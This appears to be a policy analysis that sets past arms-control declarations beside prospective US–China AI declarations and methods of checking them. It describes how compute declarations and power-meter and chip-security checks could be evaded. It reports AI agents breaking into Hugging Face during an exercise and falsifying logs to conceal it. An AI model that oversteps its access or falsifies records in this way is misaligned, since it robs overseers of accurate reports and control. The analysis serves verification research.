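The balance worked because the foreign supplier had given UNSCOM the delivery figures and the engines' serial numbers. Inspectors could excavate the wreckage and check it against records that did not come from Iraq. They were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles.

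UNSCOM did not try to balance Iraq's production of biological weapons against their destruction, because it had no firm figure for either. Bacteria cannot be traced by serial number, and Iraq said it had killed the bulk agent with chemicals and dumped it at the site where it was made. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the Iraq war, also lists gaps in the account of chemical weapons, including some 16,000 unfilled munitions, 550 shells of mustard agent and about 4,000 tonnes of chemical ingredients. It concludes that UNSCOM could not trace the munitions mainly because of Iraq's secret destruction.

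Iraq and UNSCOM also disagreed about who had to prove what. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosure, and that Iraq alone controlled the most important information. That was the right rule, given four years of successful deception, but a government that had destroyed both its weapons and the proof had no way to meet it. Inspectors left Iraq that December. In March 1999 a UN panel concluded that the bulk of the banned weapons was gone but that important elements remained unresolved, according to Inter Press Service.

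Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under a successor body, UNMOVIC, led by Blix. On 7 December Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages, most of it old material, and maintained that it had no banned weapons left. UNMOVIC drew up its list of unresolved issues largely from UNSCOM's 1999 report and the panel's findings, so Iraq faced the same gaps as before and had little new information to fill them. In early 2003 Iraqi officials proposed analysing the soil where they said they had dumped the anthrax, to estimate the quantity. Blix pointed out that even a good estimate of what Iraq had destroyed would not show how much it had made.

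American intelligence analysts took Iraq's past lies as evidence about the present. A US Senate review quotes their 2002 estimate in a section headed *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. The analysts noted that Iraq had denied having any offensive programme until UNSCOM confronted it over the growth medium, and they cited UNSCOM's view that Iraq could have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted. It was reasonable to give Iraq's word little weight after that, but an unreliable denial is not evidence either way, and the analysts had little recent evidence of their own. The gap in the accounts showed that nobody knew what had happened to the material, yet many officials and journalists took it as evidence of a stockpile. Blix warned the Security Council against this inference in February 2003, saying that the lack of an account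 for one item, some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, did not mean it existed.

The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group (2004) then searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no conclusive evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired smallpox virus. Iraq's declaration that it no longer had the weapons was therefore true on the main question, although a few old chemical shells turned up and one new missile, which Iraq had declared, flew further than the permitted 150 kilometres. The survey group was also troubled that Iraq had worked on making its own growth medium in the 1990s, though it had no direct evidence that anyone had used it to grow anthrax after 1991. It thought Saddam Hussein meant to revive the programmes once sanctions ended.

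Hussein Kamel told inspectors in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, according to a transcript that *Newsweek* reported on in early 2003. Governments cited his defection as proof that Iraq had lied, but paid much less attention to this statement. They had some reason for caution, because he had spent years running Iraq's concealment effort.

Fear inside Iraq made matters worse. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had worried about looking weak to Iran. Iraqi scientists had reason to fear admitting to him, or to anyone, exactly what they had done with the agents. The government needed inspectors to believe its accounts, but it had taught its officials that it was dangerous to be candid.

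### Syria's shrinking list of what was missing

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In October Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, along with 27 production facilities. The last of the declared chemicals had left the country by June 2014, even though the civil war was still going on.

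The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to examine Syria's declaration. Syria amended the declaration that year to add research sites and a facility for ricin, a poison from castor beans, and amended it more than a dozen times in all. Inspectors also found traces of nerve agents where, according to the declaration, there should have been none. In 2020 the OPCW reported that samples and other evidence indicated Syria had produced or loaded nerve agent at a plant it had declared as never used for chemical weapons.

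Each amendment made the declaration more accurate but also damaged the government's credibility. An honest government that joined an agreement in a hurry during a war might need to correct its first list. But corrections that arrive only after inspectors have found something suggest that officials are matching the list to what is already known, as Iraq did.

Syria's declared stock also gave investigators a reference sample for recognising chemicals it had kept. In April 2017, nearly three years after Syria had supposedly surrendered all its chemical weapons, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Sarin carries impurities from its ingredients. A joint UN and OPCW investigation found that the impurities in samples from the town matched those in the ingredient Syria had handed over in 2014, and held the government responsible. Syria and its ally Russia rejected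 the finding.

By late 2024 the OPCW's team had raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and closed seven. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria had either not declared or not shown it had destroyed.

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. In March inspectors began visiting sites and seeking documents and witnesses that the old government had kept from them. *The New York Times* reported in April that the OPCW suspected there were more than 100 chemical weapons sites in Syria, about four times the number of production facilities that Assad had declared. The figure came from intelligence, outside researchers and non-governmental groups, and the sites still had to be checked for violations.

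Syria's new openness did not by itself produce a complete account. Fighting, looting and Israeli air strikes on suspected weapons sites had damaged places where evidence might have survived. The officials who now speak for Syria did not run the programme and may not know where all of it was, so they could make honest mistakes in completing a declaration that other people falsified.

### Accounts, samples, defectors and changes of government

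| Case | What cast doubt on the declaration | What later opened the records | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, biological weapons, 1991–95 | Import and supplier records | A defection, then hidden documents | How much agent Iraq made |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Samples of plutonium and waste | Nothing | How much plutonium it had separated |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Old gaps and earlier lies | Invasion, which showed the denial was largely true | Exact quantities destroyed in 1991 |
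| Syria, from 2013 | Samples, and the amendments themselves | The fall of the government | What remained, and where |

Inspectors relied on accounts and samples early in every case because these were available while the government was still lying. Accounts were most useful when an outsider, such as the missile supplier, had written one side of them, and useless when the state controlled both sides. Samples were harder for a state to dispute or prepare for, since North Korea had to explain traces it probably did not know it had left. Both kinds of evidence could show that a declaration was wrong, but they seldom showed what the true figure was.

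Defectors led inspectors to information that measurements could not provide. After Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq's leaders did not know what he would reveal, so they hurried to disclose it before he had told the inspectors anything. A defector is most useful to inspectors who already have a material balance or a sample to test his story against. When Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, there was no such evidence to support his account, and Soviet officials went on denying the biological weapons programme.

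A change of government gave the most access, but it is the least useful method because no treaty can plan on one. In Iraq, it showed that inspectors or Iraq itself had already destroyed nearly everything that governments feared, but in Syria it gave access to a programme that inspectors had long suspected was larger than declared. Before each government fell, the two countries' files looked much alike, with repeated amendments, missing records and unresolved issues, and a reader could not have told from the declarations alone which state still had the weapons.

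## What rival states might declare about AI, and where a declaration could be false

Inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Syria had a legal right to check what the governments told them, but the United States and China, the main rivals in AI, have given each other no such right. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other about incidents, but no published agreement obliged either of them to declare anything. Researchers have worked out what states could declare, and most of the ways to falsify such a declaration have counterparts in the older cases.

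### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. On 24 September, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that U.S. and Chinese officials had just held talks on AI. The White House published the results of the Washington summit late the next evening. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two sides would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz added that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

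Each government published its own text of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The texts match closely, but the American one refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. The difference matters little for a series of talks, but governments exchanging declarations would need to use the same definitions.

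The Shenzhen summit on 18 and 19 November added little. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that since September the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, but that its scope and operation remained unclear. It mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue, although analysts had expected one around the time of the summit. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or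 when officials would negotiate them.

The most specific promise concerned military AI. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have also yet to decide which operations count as major. A declaration of compliance would be very hard to test, because only the people in a command centre know whether an officer weighed a decision or simply approved a machine's proposal.

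None of these outcomes creates a binding duty to report. The September texts set up talks and a channel, the notification mechanism is only an idea to explore, and the public knows about the military promise mainly from a television interview. A confidential agreement is possible, but nothing in the public accounts suggests one.

### An incident alert is a self-report

The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to a reporting system. A government that uses it tells a rival about an event in its own territory, or one its own companies caused, and decides how to describe it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying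 each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

If the two governments have not agreed on a threshold for reporting accidents, one that keeps quiet about an accident breaks no rule. If they had agreed on one, keeping quiet about an accident above it would be a breach, and officials would have a reason to judge that an incident fell just short. Silence would still not be a false statement unless the governments also exchanged regular notices that nothing reportable had happened, like the short form that BWC members can sign when they have nothing to declare.

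Governments could also misreport the cause of an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. The victim may not be able to tell the two apart, so a government that had launched an attack would have good reason to call it an accident. Soviet officials similarly lied about the cause of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

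A rival could check more of a declaration if the harm occurred outside the reporting state. If an AI agent shut down a foreign hospital, investigators there could examine the hospital's computers, which the reporting state does not control. If a model behaved dangerously in a company's laboratory but never got out, only the company would have the evidence. A warning about such an incident might help other developers avoid the same accident, but they would have to take most of it on trust.

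### What researchers propose that states declare

A fuller system would cover activity as well as accidents. AI models consist of very large sets of numbers called weights. In training, specialised chips process huge amounts of text or other data and adjust the weights. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work also takes chips, usually thousands of them in a data centre. Most proposals for declarations focus on this computing power.

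Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that compute is the best thing to count, because high-end AI chips have fewer other uses than electricity or water and take up far more space than data and algorithms, which fit on a disk. Their working paper from the research organisation RAND, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, proposes covering compute use on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They suggest that the threshold could be much higher, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, since the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. Exempting smaller projects would limit intrusion but miss any harm that needs little compute.

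Under the proposal, organisations that own or use compute on this scale would declare their large clusters (groups of chips working together) and what they use them for. The declarations of use would include the models, the data and code that produced them, and records of how heavily the chips were used. An agreement might also require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and to report the results. The table lists these declarations, how each could be false, and a similar earlier case.

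| Declaration | What the state would report | How it could be false | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Location, owner and size of each large cluster | A cluster is missing | Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme |
| Use, by category | Which jobs each cluster ran | A forbidden job appears as a permitted one | Soviet crews entering Bryde's whales as sei whales |
| Use, by amount | How much compute each job took | A permitted job appears larger than it was, to cover another | Iraq claiming to have destroyed 89 missiles instead of 83 |
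| How a model was produced | The data, code and number of operations | A training run over a limit appears just inside it | Soviet crews adding half a metre to undersized whales |
| Evaluation results | Scores on tests for dangerous abilities | The worrying results are missing | Russia's 1992 admission, without its genetic engineering |

Baker and colleagues add that a state might truthfully declare something the agreement forbids and hope that nobody notices, for instance by listing prohibited biological data among the material it used to train a model. A long, technical declaration makes this easier, especially if few people read it, as seems to have happened with many BWC forms.

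### Why ownership is easier to declare than use

A truthful declaration of use would contain a company's most valuable secrets. A rival that obtained a model's weights could run the model without paying to develop it, and one that learned the training methods could build its own more cheaply. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres less sensitive because it would give a competitor no comparable advantage. They therefore propose technical means of keeping declarations of use confidential, such as computers that release only the result of an agreed test.

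They acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk, and that states could shield their data centres or deter attacks on them. The comparison is reassuring about locations, since a large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory and a rival's satellites may well have found it already. Declaring the number of chips would reveal more, because a rival could work out how much a country could train in a year, which satellite images don't show.

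Chips are also at the centre of the current dispute between the two governments. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and on 16 November it announced new rules to stop Chinese companies using them through data centres in other countries. China objected and threatened countermeasures. If a Chinese company held restricted chips obtained through intermediaries, a truthful declaration would reveal them to the US government. The company, and perhaps its own government, would therefore have a strong reason to omit them, even if it used them for nothing that the AI agreement forbade. American companies have no similar reason to hide their chips, so ownership might be the easier subject to declare for Washington but not for Beijing.

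### Where the historical comparisons fail

An undeclared data centre resembles Norland's unlisted plant at Culver, but it would leave less evidence than an undeclared nuclear plant. Nuclear inspectors can recognise secret work from specks of plutonium or uranium, whereas a chip used for a month of forbidden work looks the same as one used for a month of weather forecasting. Companies can also split the work between sites. Baker and colleagues note that training spread over many smaller clusters is increasingly successful, and each cluster might fall below the size that a state has to declare.

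A company can also rent compute abroad, so a list of clusters in China could be complete but leave out much of what Chinese companies use. The whaling rules dealt with a similar problem by making governments report for the ships under their jurisdiction, wherever they hunted. An AI agreement would have to specify which country declares the work: the one that hosts the cluster, the one whose company owns it, or the one whose company rents it. Baker and colleagues think every state hosting large amounts of compute would need to take part, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would have a gap even if both reported honestly.

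Computing jobs are harder to categorize than whales, because one job can be both training and use, while a Bryde's whale belongs to one species whatever the crew writes down. Developers sometimes train a model on material it generated, and a company could reasonably describe part of that work as either training or use. The BWC has a similar problem, since the same experiment can be defensive or offensive depending on its purpose. Context helps in some cases. Baker and colleagues remark that a major AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations.

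Declarations of training runs would probably not provide the kind of evidence that exposed false whale lengths. Clapham and Ivashchenko could see the bunching above the legal minimum because they had thousands of measurements. If ten companies each declared two large runs a year, three or four figures just below a limit would not show that any were false. An honest developer may also plan a run to stop just short of the limit, and can do so precisely, while a gunner has to judge the length of a swimming whale.

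Even an honest figure for training compute depends on how the developer counts. Chips often repeat calculations during training because repeating them can be faster than fetching a stored result. Baker and colleagues distinguish between counting each distinct operation once and including the repeats. If an agreement set a limit without specifying which count applied, a company could report the lower figure without lying.

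Padding is harder to detect in computing because there is no closing stock to weigh and no wreckage to dig up, as there was when Iraq overstated the number of missiles it had destroyed. An unused hour of chip time leaves nothing behind that distinguishes it from an hour spent on a secret job. However, checkers with the code and data can rerun part of a computation, which is an advantage over whaling, where a catch could not be repeated to check the crew's record.

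Evaluation results are the least like anything in the whaling or weapons records, because they would describe what a system can do, not what a state has done. Baker and colleagues describe existing evaluations as limited. Testers who put little effort into drawing out a dangerous ability may accurately report a low score for a model that has it. Unlike the Soviet scientists, who knew what was in their fermenters, these testers may not know that the ability exists. Someone who later found it could not easily show whether the testers had been careless, the test was poor or the company had arranged for a low score.

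### When the figures come from companies

The Soviet fisheries ministry ran its own fleets and knew the true catch. In the United States, private companies train the leading models, and the government would have to get most of its figures from them. A developer might understate the size of a training run to avoid a domestic safety test, and its government might unknowingly pass the figure on, like the ministry misled by its mine managers. A rival government would see that the declaration was wrong, but not that the state had made it in good faith.

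When a developer rents chips from a cloud company (a business that sells computing over the internet), the developer knows what it ran, the cloud company knows how many chips it supplied and for how long, and the government knows what the two of them told it. The cloud company's records ought to be accurate, because chip-hours are the industry's standard unit for billing. It needs true figures to charge its customers, just as the Soviet ministry needed a true log to pay its crews' bonuses. A developer that owns its chips doesn't have to bill anybody, but it probably keeps records so that it can divide the chips among its teams.

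A recent American accord on AI safety may produce more records. On 3 December White House officials met the six companies that had signed it: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They would also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor's findings could help a government check what a company tells it, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. A similar arrangement worked badly in whaling, where the ministry that ran the Soviet fleets also paid the inspectors. The milestones CNA lists do not include reports to the US government or to China.

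When a declaration proves false, other states will want to know whether to blame the company or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to find out. A host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory before foreigners do. If it reports the company, the company is probably responsible, and if it stays silent, the government is probably complicit. This would discourage officials from avoiding awkward questions, but it assumes that the government can see what its companies are doing. A regulator with too few engineers would look the same from abroad as one that was covering up. A government could also order a lie and then report the company for it, much as Iraq blamed Hussein Kamel for hiding its documents.

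AI systems can falsify the records on which a declaration is based, a source of falsehood that the older cases did not have. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. If a company compiled its incident report from those logs, it could send its government a false account that no person had written or knew to be untrue. This would count as falsification, as defined here, only if somebody noticed the discrepancy and sent the report anyway.

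### What five per cent could hide

A material balance for compute would compare the work a cluster could have done with the work its owner declared. Even a small gap between the two might conceal a lot of undeclared work.

Suppose a country declares a cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40 per cent of that maximum. The cluster then sustains 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Assume also that it runs all year and that its declared jobs account for 95 per cent of the work:

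4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second × 31.5 million seconds = 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations

5 per cent of 1.26 × 10²⁷ = about 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The missing 5 per cent would be enough for roughly three such training runs. It equals the output of 5,000 chips running all year, or of the whole cluster running for 18 days. Baker and colleagues want to cover thousands of chips running for several months, so a gap of this size could contain the kind of activity the declarations are meant to reveal.

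An owner whose chips averaged 40 per cent of the maximum could hide a 5 per cent gap by claiming that they had averaged 38 per cent. Baker and colleagues report that the figure can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and how well the engineers have set it up. The weather also affects it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. An honest owner could easily be wrong by two percentage points.

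The problem grows as countries build more data centres. With ten such clusters, a 5 per cent gap would be enough for about thirty runs the size of GPT-4's. For the gap to be smaller than one run, the declared jobs would have to account for all but 0.17 per cent of the work. Even UNSCOM left 0.24 per cent of Iraq's imported missiles unaccounted for.

Some assumptions make the example look worse than a real case might be. The missing operations might be scattered through the year in amounts too small to use for one large run. GPT-4 is also an old model by the standards of 2026, and a run three times its size would be much smaller than the largest recent ones. Other factors could make a real case worse. Developers now need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so 6 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a better model today than when GPT-4 was trained. A state could also combine a small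 gap at its declared sites with a small undeclared site. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each at about half the amount the agreement is trying to catch.

An unexplained gap would not prove that anyone had trained a secret model. Chips fail, engineers restart crashed jobs, and some hours go to tests that nobody thinks to record. But a rival government that already suspected cheating could easily treat the missing operations as evidence of a secret model, just as many officials treated the gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of hidden weapons.

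### Whether either side would want to lie

The United States and China have more reason to cheat than most states that have reported on themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that restrained its own AI development while others carried on could put itself at a strategic disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a state that secretly carried on while its rival kept the agreement would gain the advantage. The temptation is greatest when the race is close. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the United States was ahead but that China was near enough to believe it could catch up. A government that thought AI might decide the military balance would have much more to gain from cheating than Soviet whalers, who cheated for bonuses and a few years of oil.

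Neither government has suggested that the talks will slow the competition. When Bessent described the agreement on military AI in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Officials who think that way might regard a false declaration as a reasonable precaution, particularly if they also believed, as many Soviet scientists and whalers did, that the other side was lying.

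Fear of an accident gives both governments a reason to be honest. A careful state can still suffer from a careless one, since a system that escapes control or helps terrorists build a weapon may do damage far from where it was developed. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as evidence that a severe enough scare can lead enemies to cooperate fairly quickly. More immediately, if an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into a power grid in the other, the victims might take it for an attack and retaliate. A government that reported the accident promptly would help protect itself from retaliation.

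Both views are plausible, but they concern different things. A government can want its rival to know that an intrusion was accidental and still hide how many chips it has and what its best model can do. Fear of accidents is therefore a good reason to expect some honest use of an incident channel, but only a weak one to expect honest declarations of compute. McGuire suggested that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, and the analysts who spoke to VOA expected little more from the November talks than an exchange of views on risk.

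Sverdlovsk shows that a state is likely to lie about an accident when the truth would draw attention to a banned programme. The United States and China have not agreed on any limits to how powerful an AI system may be, so either government can now report an accident without admitting that it broke such a limit. If they later agreed on limits, a government whose secret system caused an accident would have to choose, as Soviet officials did in 1979, between lying and drawing attention to a violation.

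## How AI declarations could be checked, and who should see them

The United States and China have no AI declarations to check yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail how either could check the other's. Baker and colleagues adapted the nuclear inspectors' distinction between correctness and completeness to AI. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared computing jobs took place, that those jobs obeyed the agreed rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that the state had no undeclared data centres. A state that meant to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as strong as that check.

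### What random visits can find

Inspectors who cannot visit every declared site can choose some at random. Suppose a state declares 50 data centres, two of them hide something, and inspectors visit ten. A guilty site has a 40 in 50 chance of escaping a visit, and if it does, the other guilty site has a 39 in 49 chance of escaping too. The chance of visiting at least one of them is therefore

1 − (40/50 × 39/49) = 0.36, or about 36 per cent

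If a state declares N sites, k of them hide something and inspectors visit n, the general formula is

chance of visiting at least one = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Choosing sites at random again each year would improve the odds. If the state kept cheating at the same two sites, inspectors would have an 84 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them within four years. To reach 90 per cent in a single year, they would have to visit 34 of the 50 sites. If inspectors noticed the cheating on only half their visits to those sites, the chance of catching the state in the first year would fall from 36 per cent to 19.

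Inspectors can use random visits to test whether the declared sites do what the state claims, but not whether its list is complete. An undeclared data centre has no chance of being selected, even if inspectors visit all 50 declared sites. Strict inspection of the declared sites might even lead a cheating state to build an undeclared one.

### Checks on the chips

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking declarations, which they call layers. Three examine the chips and three rely on people.

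AI chips could help record the computations they run. Some already have security features that allow only approved software to start, or that keep data unreadable to others while a program runs on it, which is called confidential computing. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data, and inspectors could check the certificate without seeing the code or data. This would give them the most direct view of what the chips had done.

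But inspectors would be relying on security features that have often failed, in chips that the inspected state owns and may have designed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that confidential computing on AI chips does not yet support jobs that use several chips at once, whereas the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. This layer would also miss older chips that lack the features.

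Inspectors could instead attach their own network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts could then compare the sample with what the declared jobs should have produced. Capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that links the chips. Taps placed further away are easier to fit but would miss data that passes only between neighbouring chips. They are also useless if the operator encrypts the traffic and keeps the key.

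*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check declarations against all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would store only timestamped hashes, which are short codes computed from the data that change if the data change. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched the hashes. The method would not detect undeclared sites, which the paper leaves out of its scope.

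The remaining chip layer combines physical sensors, chiefly power meters, with reruns of declared work. Checkers would rerun random segments of a declared job on chips they trusted and see whether the results were roughly the same. If they were, and the declared jobs accounted for the electricity used, the chips could have done little hidden work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much room a power meter leaves. The energy cost of an operation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. An operator can therefore run its declared work cheaply, let inspectors suppose that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Leaving aside the energy for cooling and idling, the most it could hide is

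hidden operations = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy cost of a declared operation) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

Suppose a declared operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and a hidden one as little as 0.5. The operator could then hide as many operations as it declared, if the chips had time to run them.

Measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to match honest energy use still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which include reruns of the declared work, the upper bound fell to 0.059. For the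 invented cluster of 100,000 chips, even 0.059 would leave room for up to 1.9 × 10²⁶ hidden operations a year, or about nine training runs the size of GPT-4's.

These results come from experiments on chips, not from inspections of a working data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also reports chip experiments, testing a related method by measuring the current drawn by a newer NVIDIA chip, the H200. Reruns also need a computing cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected state would guard the room and control what information left it. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the work still to do.

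### Checks that depend on people

Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Informant programmes would help employees report violations. In interviews, employees might unintentionally reveal inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could recruit sources and intercept messages without the inspected state's consent.

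All three layers can test any part of a declaration, and none needs new technology. They also make the chips harder to tamper with, because a state would need engineers to defeat the security features, and any of those engineers could inform on it.

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these layers would work, since a violator might involve only a few loyal people and watch them closely. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people and still stayed secret for years, which supports their doubt. Intelligence agencies may also be unable to share their evidence, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a company is doing.

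### What inspectors could use soon

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long verification methods would take to develop, assuming that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade them. The table lists six methods they rate highly feasible.

| Method | What it would check | Time to develop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
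| Register of chips | Who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year | Chips that nobody registers |
| Satellite photographs | New data centres, chip factories and power supplies | Under 1 year | Whether a data centre holds AI chips |
| Tracking of experts | Whether specialists have joined a secret project | Under 1 year | Specialists unknown to the inspectors |
| Monitored gates and fences | Chips entering or leaving a declared site | Under 2 years | Everything at undeclared sites |
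| Timed signals between chips and distant servers | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | A chip whose secret key someone has copied |
| Seals and casings that show damage | Whether anyone has tampered with a chip | 1–5 years | Nothing stops the tampering itself |

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart considered need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could already count a random sample of chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none were removed.

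They also suggest limiting what chips can do, so that inspectors need not find out how the chips are being used. Operators would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not easily share the large amounts of data needed to train one big model together. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them by camera without seeing any code. The limits would slow some permitted work, such as generating video, and a new training method might get round them.

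Inspectors who had brief access to the code could also record how much power a permitted job used, and afterwards check only that power use stayed close to that pattern. Scher and Thiergart expect that simple power readings would be easy to evade without such a baseline, for instance by running training 20 per cent more slowly so that it resembles ordinary use.

Checking declared test results is harder. Inspectors must confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses, without either side learning the other's secrets. Chips with confidential computing could help with both problems if they were secure enough, but they would not improve a poor test of dangerous abilities.

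### Finding a site that is on no list

Inspectors need evidence from outside the declaration to find undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

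Inspectors could use production records to draw up a material balance, in which the chips made, minus those destroyed, should equal the chips at declared sites. The figures are currently incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unexplained, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

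Even excellent accounting would leave many chips unexplained. UNSCOM accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 imported missiles. If inspectors did as well with 20.2 million chips, about 49,000 would remain unexplained, enough for a large secret cluster. UNSCOM also had serial numbers from a foreign supplier. Chinese companies such as Huawei design their own AI chips, and for any also made in China, inspectors would need access to the factories.

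Satellites can find large sites without the state's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite photographs. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

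Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts is unusual for an office, but smelters, chemical works and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too, and American officials have identified 137 of the mines in the United States alone. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding a site could block.

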